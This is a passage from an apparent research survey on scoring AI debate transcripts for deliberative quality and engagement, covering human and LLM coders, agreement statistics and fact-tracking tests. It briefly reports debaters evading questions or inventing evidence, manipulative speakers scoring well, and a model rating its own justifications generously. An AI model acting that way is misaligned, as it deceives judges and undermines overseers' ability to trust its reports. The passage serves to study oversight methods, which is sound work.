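Two careful coders could easily disagree about the second reply. One might follow the Harman example and give it 3, while the other might decide that A ignored the objection and give it 0. Researchers therefore have two people code the same material separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which they agree, but this can be high by luck. If two coders each mark 90% of turns as responses at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

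κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Two of the index's creators coded the Commons debate. They agreed on 91.5% of 504 decisions, though some of these were easy, as every speech got the same score for participation and for constructive politics. Kappa was 0.84 for respect for demands, 0.62 for level of justification and 0.56 for counterarguments, the lowest of all.

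The agreement figure for counterarguments rests on very few cases. The coders agreed on 89.3% of the 56 speeches, and the reported kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 76%. Mostly, they agreed that a speech had no counterargument. At least one coder found a counterargument in ten of the speeches, and the coders gave the same score in only four of those. AI debates have counterarguments in nearly every turn after the openings, so they would test this category much better.

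Stromer-Galley reported higher values of 0.97 for turn type, 0.86 for whether speakers supported their opinions and 0.83 for whether they used other participants' points as support. The two coders had spent nearly two months developing and training with the scheme, and the figures come from three of the 23 groups. The coders' decisions were also simpler. An opinion counted as supported if it came with some elaboration, such as "because I think it solves the problems we face".

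Stromer-Galley thought Graham and Witschge's scheme too complicated for coders to apply accurately. Codes that measure engagement more closely are probably harder to apply reliably, since deciding whether a reply meets an objection takes more interpretation than deciding whether it stays on topic. But high agreement doesn't make a code useful. For example, coders would easily agree that all three of A's replies are responses.

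### Measures taken outside the transcript

Some researchers question the participants directly. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, asked people for the reasons behind their own opinions and the reasons someone might hold the opposite opinion. A person's argument repertoire is the set of relevant reasons they give for both sides. People with larger repertoires were more likely to attend online discussion groups during the 2000 US presidential campaign.

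If a person can explain the other side's reasons, that is some evidence of having thought about them. It is weaker evidence for a language model, which can usually list arguments on both sides of a question without having debated it. One could therefore ask a debater for the other side's reasons both before and after the exchange. If only debater A's second answer mentions the town's change of name, A has taken in B's argument but may still not have answered it.

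The Deliberative Reason Index tests whether people's views fit together better after a discussion. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object that the Discourse Quality Index rewards good procedure whether or not anyone is weighing the relevant considerations. They instead survey each participant privately before and after the discussion. Participants sort about 20 to 40 statements on the topic by how much they agree, and rank a handful of policy options.

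For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their views on the statements, c, and another between their rankings of the options, p. If the two people understand the issue in the same way, they should disagree about policy roughly as much as they disagree about the considerations behind it. On a graph of c against p, a perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal, and the distance from it is

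d = |c − p| / √2.

A pair with c = 0.7 and p = 0.1 agree on most considerations but hardly at all on what to do, so d is 0.42. A pair with −0.5 on both disagree to the same degree about the considerations and about what to do, so d is 0. The index combines these distances over all pairs, and smaller distances give a higher score. A group can therefore score well without reaching a consensus.

One of the groups was a citizens' jury on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Its score rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49. The members had agreed on many considerations from the start but not on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both sides in the public argument. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums they examined. In a study in Uppsala, scores rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but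 not in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

This method would give perverse results for two debaters with assigned sides. If there are two possible answers and each debater has to rank its own first, p is always −1. The distance is then smallest when they disagree about every consideration. Suppose A accepts some of B's sound points, so that c rises from −0.8 to −0.4. The distance triples, from 0.14 to 0.42, so A's concessions lower the score. The index would be better suited to collaborative debate or to a panel of judges surveyed before and after reading a debate.

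### Do the scales suit advocacy?

Deliberative quality scales are based on an ideal of discussion in which people look for agreement and say what they believe. Debaters with assigned sides do neither, so the scales may not apply to them.

The Commons debate is a partial answer, because it was thoroughly adversarial and coders could still score it. But some categories did not work well there. All 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics, as would any debater that sticks to its assigned side. Respect for others' demands tended to fall as the other scores rose. Steenbergen and colleagues thought this might reflect the competitiveness of British politics, but they could check it on only nine speeches.

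A larger analysis gives a stronger reason not to add the scores together. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs report a correlation of only 0.08 between sophisticated justification and respect for demands and counterarguments across 29 parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States and Germany. They suggest that speakers in public debates may give long justifications to promote their party rather than to address the other speakers. An AI debater speaking to a judge is in much the same position, so its justification score is weak evidence of whether it is engaging with its opponent.

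Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because coders cannot observe what speakers really want. The index can therefore be used for debaters who argue for an assigned side, but a manipulative speaker can also score very well. Neblo and colleagues later asked coders with varied political views whether arguments were sincere. The coders agreed about 80% of the time, but this does not show that they were right. Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) describe a broader conception of deliberation that often relaxes the requirement of sincerity. For oversight, whether A invented the newspaper matters much more than whether A really wants the museum to buy the letter.

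The objection therefore holds for compromise, politeness and sincerity of position, but not for answering counterarguments. Good advocacy requires that as much as good discussion does, since a barrister, for example, has to address the other side's best evidence to do the job well.

Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs also propose a scale from 0 to 4 on which a speaker who gives a decent reason but never refers to what others have said scores 1, however sophisticated the reason. A speaker must refer to others to reach 2, add a sophisticated justification to reach 3, and also be explicitly respectful to reach 4. When they applied the scale to 180 participants in Europolis, a discussion event for citizens from across Europe, about 28% reached the top level. For AI debate, one could keep the order of the levels but require an answer to the objection instead of a reference to others, and drop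 the respect requirement. A's newspaper reply would then score higher than both of the evasive ones.

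## Scoring AI debate transcripts for deliberative quality

Coding speeches by hand is slow and expensive. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) estimated that an expert coder costs about $10 per speech, while a cheap language model costs little more than a cent. At that price, researchers can score every turn of thousands of AI debates, and many now use an LLM coder, a language model that scores speeches by a rubric in place of a trained person. The scores help with oversight only if careful readers would give similar ones, and only if debaters who answer each other score higher than debaters who only sound as if they do.

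### How an LLM coder scores a speech

Bosley's prompt contains roughly what a human coder would receive. In it, Bosley tells the model to act as an expert political scientist, explains the theory behind the Discourse Quality Index and defines every score. The prompt can also include up to 100 example speeches with the scores experts gave them. The preceding speeches in the debate and the speech to score come next. For each category, the model writes a short reason and then a score.

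A coder's judgment depends on how much of the debate the coder can see. Bosley included only the first 500 characters (about 80 words) of each of the four preceding speeches, so a coder can't tell whether a speaker answered or misquoted an objection that came later in one of them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave their coders the whole discussion up to the turn being scored.

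Another score, reciprocity, is 1 if the turn "engages a specific prior point" and 0 if it ignores the other speakers. A score of 1 is easy to get. In the dispute over the letter dated 1862, one of debater A's possible replies praised B's objection about the letterhead and then moved on without answering it. That reply would probably score 1 because it mentions a specific point.

A model may score the same speech differently from one run to the next, so researchers often combine several runs. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, used four models. One prompt turned the rubric for a category into a list of steps, and another applied those steps to a single speech. Each model did this five times. Liu took the median of each model's scores, then the median of those four results. When the final median fell between two scores, Liu chose the lower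 one.

### Agreement with human coders

Bosley compared models' scores with those experts had given to about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress. Without examples, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' by 0.67 points on average, and two cheaper models' scores differed by just under 1 point. With 25 examples, the error of DeepSeek Coder, one of the cheaper models, fell to 0.43. The others needed about 50 examples to do as well. In a journal version with newer models, Bosley (2025) again found that the gains levelled off at 25 to 50 examples.

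Counterarguments were harder. DeepSeek Coder was still off by about 0.9 points after some 20 examples, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Bosley treated an average error of 1 point as roughly the level of a good human coder, which seems too generous. Some of the seven scales run only from 0 to 1 or 0 to 2. A coder that ignored the speech and always gave the midpoint of each scale would be off by at most about 1.4 points on average, and usually by less.

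Liu's bachelor's thesis, submitted to Delft University of Technology in June 2026, uses a stricter test. Two people and the four-model panel scored 200 short excerpts from House of Commons debates on public safety, in three categories. Liu decided in advance that the models could stand in for a person if their agreement with the lead coder was within 0.10 of the agreement between the two people. The whole confidence interval for the difference had to fall within that range.

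| Category | Agreement between the two people (AC1) | Agreement between the models and the lead coder (AC1) | Difference, with 95% interval | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.05 |

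The models passed in all three categories, but the last column makes this less impressive. Liu had planned to rely on Cohen's kappa but switched to Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when most items get the same score. The switch is reasonable for respect for groups, because about 90% of the excerpts got the neutral score, and kappa can then be close to zero even though the coders rarely differ.

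This test is harder to defend for counterarguments, because the two human coders hardly agreed more than chance would predict about which speakers had dealt with an objection (kappa = 0.05). The lead coder gave the top score to 48% of the excerpts, and the other coder gave it to 1%. The models therefore passed by agreeing with the lead coder about as poorly as the other coder did.

The counterargument category matters most for measuring engagement, but the two coders disagreed on how to score it. Liu, who wrote the rubric and was the lead coder, blames the rubric's wording. Liu gave the top score to any real engagement with an opposing view, while the other coder gave it only to explicit rebuttals that named the view. They tended to differ when a speaker anticipated an objection nobody had voiced, or named a position only to dismiss it. Liu recommends that people check the models' counterargument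 scores or leave them out until the rubric is clearer.

Jang and colleagues had similar trouble with discussions between AI agents. Two of the researchers and two LLM coders, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently scored the same 105 turns. The table gives their agreement as weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Category | Two people | Two LLM coders | One person and one LLM coder |
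|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Common good | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

On reciprocity, the LLM coders agreed with each other far more than the human coders did. The LLMs may have applied the rule more consistently, or they may have relied on the same superficial cue, such as another speaker's name, that the human coders gave less weight. The agreement figures fit both explanations.

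This is a problem for treating agreement between models from different developers as a sign that a rubric is reliable. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) propose doing so in *From DQI to C-DQI*, because such models probably have different biases. They accept that agreement does not make the scores valid, so they also compared the scores with a separate overall rating of each conversation. Across 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament, they found correlations above 0.58. But the separate rating also came from a language model, although people had checked it.

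A model should probably not score its own debates. Jang and colleagues scored discussions produced by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which rated its own justifications at 2.75 out of 3. The two other coders gave them 1.95 on average, and the researchers left GPT-6-sol's scores out of their main results. The higher scores may not reflect a bias toward its own work, since GPT-6-sol may rate all justifications generously. Testing this would require having it score other models' debates too.

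A related worry applies to an experiment on 1,173 people in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Some participants talked through their views with an AI chatbot before discussing a policy in groups of three. Their groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an adapted version of the index than groups that had watched an unrelated video. However, the same Gemma model served as both the chatbot and the LLM coder, so it may have scored messages higher for phrasing that people had just picked up from it. Li and colleagues found the coder consistent with a Gemini model, and with people on 108 messages, but these checks might not reveal this bias.

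### Good scores without much disagreement

Researchers soon noticed that language models do well on these rubrics. The workshop paper *Towards Deliberating Agents* (Karanam, Jahanbakhsh and Koyejo, 2024) introduced an early rubric of this kind for AI agents, the LLM-Deliberation Quality Index. In simulated policy discussions, GPT-4 scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning but only 3.41 for asking questions and 2.43 for storytelling. The low score for questions matters more in judged debate, because a debater can do without stories but needs questions to make its opponent commit to specific claims.

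Karanam and colleagues also found that models showing more respect for others' arguments changed their opinions more. They suspected that models have difficulty granting a valid point while keeping their own position. A good debater in a judged debate has to be able to do both.

*Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) introduced a much larger test called DelibSim, in which groups of five AI agents discuss questions that real citizens' assemblies have considered. It scores their speeches with AQuA, an automated measure that Behrendt and colleagues based on the index in 2024. AQuA uses 20 small language models, each trained to rate one feature of a comment, such as its respectfulness. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) gives the formula for a comment c as

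s(c) = w₁f₁(c) + w₂f₂(c) + … + w₂₀f₂₀(c),

where each f is the rating for one feature and each w is its weight. The weights depend on how closely each feature correlates with experts' assessments, as *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains. Since AQuA scores one comment at a time, a group can do well by exchanging polite, well-argued speeches that all say much the same thing.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyses 1,980 DelibSim runs with 11 combinations of models and settings. In 660 of them, the agents only answered a survey twice, to show how much their answers varied without any discussion. In the other 1,320, the agents averaged 2.94 on AQuA, compared with 2.98 for people at the Europolis event. The gap just missed statistical significance, and it was only about a tenth of the human standard deviation, so it hardly matters.

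The agents' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.43 for people. Flechtner's human figure comes from 910 scores, apparently for single contributions, while the agents' figure seems to describe whole ten-turn discussions. If so, averaging could explain the difference, because the average of ten independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.43 has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

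Other measures set the agents apart from people more clearly. Flechtner used surveys from before and after each discussion to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's views fit together. With detailed instructions for deliberating, the agents gained 0.029, compared with 0.099 for the people in the original assemblies. The agents' gain was largest, at about 0.24, on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their score fell on ethical questions, such as how to deal with begging in Uppsala.

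The agents also had little to disagree about. The distance between group members' survey answers started at about 6.5 for agents and 18.8 for people. People then moved closer together, while the agents moved slightly further apart. Flechtner reports that agents in the transcripts acknowledged each other's contributions and built on them, but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared view.

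The lack of disagreement might have come from giving every agent the same instructions, so Flechtner ran a small follow-up of 60 discussions in which agents had different values, taken from real survey answers. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the Deliberative Reason Index still did not improve. Assigning sides would also make AI debaters disagree, at least nominally. However, the AQuA scores alone did not show that disagreement was missing.

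### Whether scores track correctness

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) set out to examine whether debaters with the right answer get higher scores than debaters with the wrong one, which would be valuable to know for oversight. In their system, one model argues for a solution, another criticises the argument, and a third gives the final answer. An LLM coder rates the first two models on following instructions, justification and use of evidence.

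The researchers planned to compare these ratings with the correctness of the final answer in essay marking, mathematics and factual questions, but they report no such comparison. Their results cover only essay marking, and only the correlation between the ratings and the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words it wrote. This correlation averaged 0.34 for the model making the case and 0.18 for the critic. Both figures are probably too high, because they average the strongest of many correlations the researchers tried. A very similar study, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), explicitly excludes the accuracy of the final score.

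Scores for reasoning quality may be only weakly linked to whether the debater is right. Keramati and colleagues told the coder not to consider whether the debater's position was correct, so a well-organised case for a false answer could get full marks. This keeps the quality of the reasoning separate from the verdict, but somebody still has to check how the two are related by comparing the scores for the right and wrong sides in debates on questions with known answers.

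### Six agents discussing policy

Jang and colleagues tested whether good scores go together with real influence between speakers. They gave language models profiles of fictional Korean citizens and had the models discuss policy in groups of six. One question was whether to tackle environmental problems through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts.

Three agents usually started on each side. Each spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said before. The researchers privately asked every agent which position it was closer to, before the discussion and after each round. There was no judge, so the setup resembles collaborative debate more than judged debate, although the agents did not have to reach a joint answer.

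The LLM coders scored 35 discussions by GPT-6-sol, or 630 turns. The discussions were good by the usual standards. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. Respect scores stayed about the same, but justification scores fell from 2.10 to 1.82 out of 3. The two human coders also saw justification fall.

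Reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.87 in the second and 0.94 in the third. Part of this rise occurs because the first of the six speakers has nobody to reply to, so the first-round average can't exceed 5/6, or 0.83. If all the first speakers scored 0, the other five averaged 0.84. Reciprocity among agents who could reply to someone then rose from about 0.84 to 0.94, less than half the raw increase.

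The agents also seemed open to persuasion. Depending on the setup, 35% to 50% of them changed sides over the three rounds, and most evenly split groups ended with a clear majority.

### Groups in which nobody changed sides

Jang and colleagues then made the agents hold their positions. In some groups, the first prompt included a line telling each agent which side it supported, either the one it had chosen in the survey or one the researchers had assigned. In others, each agent opened by arguing for an assigned side. The LLM coders scored ten groups of each kind and ten that had received no reminder. The figures are averages over all three rounds.

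| Group | Changed sides | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) | Reciprocity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 47% | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Reminder of chosen side | 0% | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.94 |
| Reminder of assigned side | 0% | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.94 |
| Opening argument for assigned side | 0% | 1.96 | 1.18 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Agents that never changed sides scored higher on every measure except the common good. Averaged over the three kinds of group, they scored 0.96 for reciprocity, against 0.85 for groups in which nearly half the agents changed sides. The difference in scores for respect was larger. Perhaps an agent that keeps disagreeing is more likely to begin by granting that the other side has a point.

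The reciprocity scores also reached their maximum in all three kinds of group. In groups with a reminder, one of the 18 turns has nothing before it to answer, so the maximum is 17/18, or 0.94. In groups with opening arguments, even the first speaker has something to reply to, so the maximum is 1.00. When every turn counts as a reply, the score can't distinguish a debater that refutes an objection from one that only mentions it.

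Jang and colleagues conclude that such scores don't show whether agents updated their views. Their conclusion holds for the side an agent chose, which is all the private survey recorded, but an agent can keep its side and still adjust its arguments. The comparison therefore shows that a group can score high without anyone changing sides, but it doesn't show that the agents in these groups ignored each other.

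### Agents that heard only themselves

When agents did change sides, it was mostly not because of the other agents. As a no-peer control, Jang and colleagues reran the evenly split groups with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns, and the groups reached almost the same final positions. For example, an average of 5.7 of the six agents ended up in favour of putting environmental protection before economic growth, whether or not they saw the others' speeches.

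Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in discussions and 39% to 44% did in monologues. For five of the models, the 90% interval for the difference in average final count between discussions and monologues stayed within half an agent per group. For Qwen 3.8 Flash, it ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

The other speakers did have some effect, which partly cancels out in the averages. In a group-by-group comparison, GPT-6-sol's discussions differed from its monologues by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. The figure was 1.2 agents on the question that split the agents most evenly, penalties versus voluntary efforts. Other speakers may have more influence when a model has no strong leaning.

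Most of the movement seems to have come from the agents' own speeches. Asking GPT-6-sol the survey question again without any discussion changed 16% of its answers but left the groups close to an even split. Groups moved to one side only when the agents also spoke. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol groups ended in similar positions whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each.

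The monologues scored slightly higher than the discussions, averaging 2.15 against 1.95 for justification, 1.43 against 1.34 for the common good, and 1.28 against 1.25 for respect. Some agents earned marks for respecting other people's views although they had not read any. Jang and colleagues did not score monologues for reciprocity because there was nobody to reply to.

### The same argument from different sources

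Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed in 2017 for a public consultation on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Support for finishing them barely changed during the real panel's three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. In the simulated discussions, support moved by up to 18 percentage points, and a majority of agents ended up against finishing the reactors with all six models. When the same agents gave monologues instead, final support was within 9 points of its level after the discussions.

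The researchers used these agents to test whether an argument's apparent source matters. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and changed only the label, which attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn, an expert, another participant, or nobody in particular.

With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. More agents switched for the expert label than for the participant label in every model except Claude Haiku 5.5.

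The wording was identical, so the quality of the argument can't explain these differences. But the 93% probably doesn't reflect persuasion in the usual sense, because an agent that sees itself arguing for the other side may conclude that it has already switched and answer accordingly. A separate run with GPT-6-sol also suggests this. Agents that had opened with an argument for their assigned side never switched, but 47% did when their own turns were hidden during the survey. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference.

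The low figure for other participants is more worrying for debate, because an opponent's argument always carries this kind of label. Jang and colleagues did not test the label "opponent", which might make agents discount an argument even more or examine it more closely.

### Scoring debaters that must keep their side

Judged debate resembles the groups in which nobody changed sides, because debaters usually know from the start which answer they have to defend. Keeping to that answer is not a fault, because the judge needs the best case for each side. If a debater concedes halfway through, the judge hears only one side from then on, much as in consultancy.

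A high score suggests that a debater gives reasons, stays polite and mentions what others have said, but it doesn't show that the debater would have argued differently without an opponent, which responsiveness requires.

Low scores are more useful than high ones, because language models get high marks for reciprocity so easily that a 0 is unusual when there was something to answer. A developer could have LLM coders from other model families flag these turns for a person to read. Some will be harmless, for example because the debater skipped a minor objection to attack a more important error. In others, the debater will have avoided a question it could not answer.

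## Following single arguments from one speaker to the next

When an LLM coder scores whole turns, a debater that refutes two weak objections and ignores a strong one may get full marks for reciprocity. Tracking a single argument, fact or question and checking what the other side does with it avoids this problem. The simplest methods only count shared words. More informative methods need someone to know in advance which facts matter or where the mistakes are.

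### Talking points in public debates

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) follows arguments through 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. In each debate, two teams of experts argue for and against a motion. Each speaker gives a seven-minute opening, the teams argue with each other for about half an hour, and each speaker then closes in two minutes. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins.

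To find each side's talking points, the researchers compared how often the two teams used each word in their openings, before either had replied to the other. For each word they calculated the log-odds ratio

δ = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₂ / (1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the word in each team's speech, smoothed so that rare words don't produce extreme values. They divided δ by its standard error and kept the 20 most distinctive words for each side. When the motion was "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour had words such as "debt" and "boomer", and the side against had "economy" and "volunteer".

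A team's self-coverage is the share of its content words that come from its own list, and its opponent-coverage is the share that come from the other side's list. Teams always used more words from their own list. But when the discussion began, self-coverage dropped sharply and opponent-coverage rose, so the teams were not just continuing their openings.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at words that a debater first used during the discussion and that the opponents then used at least twice. Each debate had about ten. Winning teams adopted more of these words from their opponents than losing teams did. Three readers checked 50 of the words in context and found that the opponents had used 26 to challenge a point and 7 to support one, while 4 were unclear. The readers rejected the other 13 and noted that the two sides often meant different things by the same word.

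A statistical model that used only these measures predicted the winner 63% of the time, or 65% when it kept only the most useful ones. Predictions from laughter and applause were right 60% of the time, and those from the number of words and turns were no better than guessing. So teams that dealt with their opponents' points tended to win over the audience. But the motions had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that these teams were right more often.

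Counting words doesn't distinguish answering an argument from merely mentioning it. In the dispute over the letter, the town's name, "Milbrook", would be one of debater B's talking points. Debater A's coverage of it rises just as much if A calls the Milbrook question interesting and moves on as it does if A cites the 1859 newspaper. However, self-coverage can show when a debater silently drops a point, which most coding schemes miss. If A stops mentioning the letterhead after reading B's objection, A's use of that word falls to zero. The fall doesn't prove that B caused it, but a researcher can use it to decide where to look.

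### Replies that depend on the previous turn

Education researchers use the term "uptake" for building on what someone has just said. A teacher can do this by repeating or rephrasing a pupil's words, answering a question, or asking the pupil to go further. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked experienced teachers and classroom observers to rate the uptake in 2,246 exchanges from American mathematics lessons as low, medium or high. The raters gave a high rating to an exchange in which a pupil explained that 70 minus 10 is 60 and the teacher asked "Why did we take away 10?", and a low rating to one in which a pupil defined an obtuse angle and the teacher told the class to put their pencils down.

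Their measure rests on a simple idea. If nobody could tell a teacher's real reply from a random remark taken from another exchange, the reply can't have depended much on what the pupil said. Let p(t, s) be the probability a classifier gives that t is the real reply to s, and let T′ be a random reply. The dependence of t on s is then

pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ [log p(t, s) + E log(1 − p(T′, s))],

where E is the average over random replies. The name stands for pointwise Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and approaches log 2 when the classifier is always right. (The published formula has a minus sign before the ½, which must be a slip, since it would give unrelated replies higher scores than related ones.)

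To estimate this, the researchers trained a small language model on 259,000 real exchanges, each paired with three random replies, and used the model's estimated probability that a reply was real as the uptake score. These scores had a correlation of 0.540 with the human ratings, only slightly better than the 0.523 from counting how many of the pupil's words the teacher repeated. However, Demszky and colleagues report that the model's scores were associated with better teaching in all three sets of lessons they examined, while the simpler measures lacked this consistency.

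The choice of random replies matters a great deal when using this method on AI debates. If they come from debates on other questions, the classifier could easily pick out any speech about the letter as the real one, even a speech that A had prepared before reading B's objection. It would then be measuring whether A stayed on topic. A harder test would use speeches that A wrote about the same letter in response to different objections. If the classifier can't tell which speech answers the point about Milbrook, A is probably giving much the same speech every time.

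An unfair reply can still get a high score. A debater that attacks a made-up quotation can score well, because the quotation will usually share the opponent's vocabulary.

### Checking answers to direct questions

Questions are easier to follow than arguments, because a question calls for a particular kind of reply. This matters for oversight because debaters with the wrong answer often ignored questions in the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019.

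Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, measured how often participants in simulated public meetings addressed the questions they were asked. They trained language models on transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then had the models act as the participants. They used GPT-5 to classify whether each response addressed its question. They call the share of questions that were addressed "deliberative responsiveness".

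They validated the check on 50 exchanges, each judged by three online workers who could also answer "unclear". After they removed the unclear judgements, GPT-5's judgements matched those of individual workers 77% of the time and the majority's 80% of the time. This is reasonable but not strong evidence. If most of the 50 responses did address the question, always answering yes would also have matched the workers' judgements most of the time. The instructions also accepted responses that merely acknowledged the question, so an evasive response could pass the check.

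Training on real meetings raised the Qwen model's score from about 47% to 79% but lowered the Llama model's from about 83% to 66%. People in real meetings do not answer every question, so a model that imitates them well may answer fewer than one trained as a helpful assistant. A developer using this check for oversight would want a stricter version that tests whether the response gives the requested information. It should also cover later turns, since a debater with a word limit may reasonably answer the most important question first.

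### Planting facts and counting the survivors

With all these methods, researchers have to find the important points in speeches they did not control. They can instead give each speaker known facts and see which facts are still in use at the end. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called DelibTrace that does this.

They took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke each background text into at most 15 atomic facts, short statements that one can check separately. It marked a fact as critical if it could influence the answer. In the museum case, "the town took the name Milbrook in 1871" would be critical, and the length of the letter probably would not. Three human annotators checked a sample. They matched 77% of the labels for critical facts but agreed only moderately with each other, so these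 labels are the least certain part of the method.

GPT-5 then divided the facts among four agents. Every fact went to at least one agent, and each agent received some critical facts but not all the facts. The researchers also assigned each agent a starting answer. Each agent had to mention all its facts in its opening post. Over three further rounds, the agents read each other's posts and wrote a new paragraph giving their updated view. The instructions told them to keep their known facts as far as possible.

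After each round, a language model listed the facts that still appeared in the posts. The researchers compared this list with the original one using the Jaccard index,

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. They calculated it for the whole group and for each agent.

The group version of the index is essentially the share of the original facts that at least one agent still mentions. The version for individual agents also falls when an agent learns something. If an agent starts with six facts, keeps them all and adds six from other agents, its score is 6/12, or 0.5, the same as if it had forgotten half of its facts and learned nothing. The drops of 61 to 85 percentage points that Wan and colleagues report for individual agents therefore combine forgetting with learning, and the group figures are better evidence that facts were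 lost.

The table shows the share of critical facts that the groups still mentioned after three rounds in which everybody could read everybody else.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Losses ranged from 22% to 73% across all groups, including those in which agents could read only some of the others. Meanwhile, the agents' answers became more alike. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is highest when the group splits evenly and zero when everybody agrees.

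Agents would lose some facts even without discussion, since each rewrite can leave something out. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents continue for three rounds without seeing each other's posts. On the news questions, these agents lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in full discussion, so most of the loss depended on reading the others' posts. Pressure to agree may have caused it, but agents also had to respond to several others in one paragraph, which left less room for their own facts.

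Agreement does not seem to have been the main cause, because agents told to be stubborn remained much more divided than other agents but kept nearly the same number of facts. If this carries over to judged debate, assigning sides will keep debaters in disagreement without ensuring that they retain their evidence.

The losses affected what a reader could learn from the discussion. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds supported a misleading account of the issue in 65% of the moral dilemmas and 58% of the news cases. The remaining facts were also more general than the lost ones.

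The same method can follow a false claim. Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation about a news story and had it join a discussion with GPT-4.1 agents that had true facts. By the end, 37% of these other agents had included the misinformation in their own conclusions, although GPT-4.1 recognised all of it as false when it could read the full article. Together, the agents had the facts they needed, but they did not use them to challenge the claim.

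In judged debate, the judge can normally read the whole transcript, so a fact remains available even if later speeches omit it. Tracking whether the opponent answers a planted fact is therefore more useful than tracking whether anybody repeats it. An experimenter could give only debater B the date the town changed its name, then record whether B mentions it, whether A responds to that specific point, and whether the response is correct. Planting several facts of different importance could also show whether A answers the strongest or only the easiest.

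### The same answer for different reasons

Agents may also agree on an answer without accepting each other's reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three medical agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. A majority vote shows perfect agreement, even though only the second explanation is right.

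Wang and Yang developed a measure called CARA, short for Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment, for agents that reach the same answer. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares every step a with every step b from another agent:

align(a, b) = −1 if a classifier finds a contradiction, and otherwise the cosine similarity of a and b.

Cosine similarity is higher when two passages have more similar meanings. Each step receives the score of its best match in the other agent's reasoning, and CARA averages these scores over all steps and pairs of agents. A separate contradiction rate gives the share of steps whose best match scores −1. As written, the formula counts a step as a contradiction only if it contradicts every step of the other agent's reasoning. One harmless sentence about the patient's heartbeat could therefore keep a direct contradiction about how the drug works from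 being counted.

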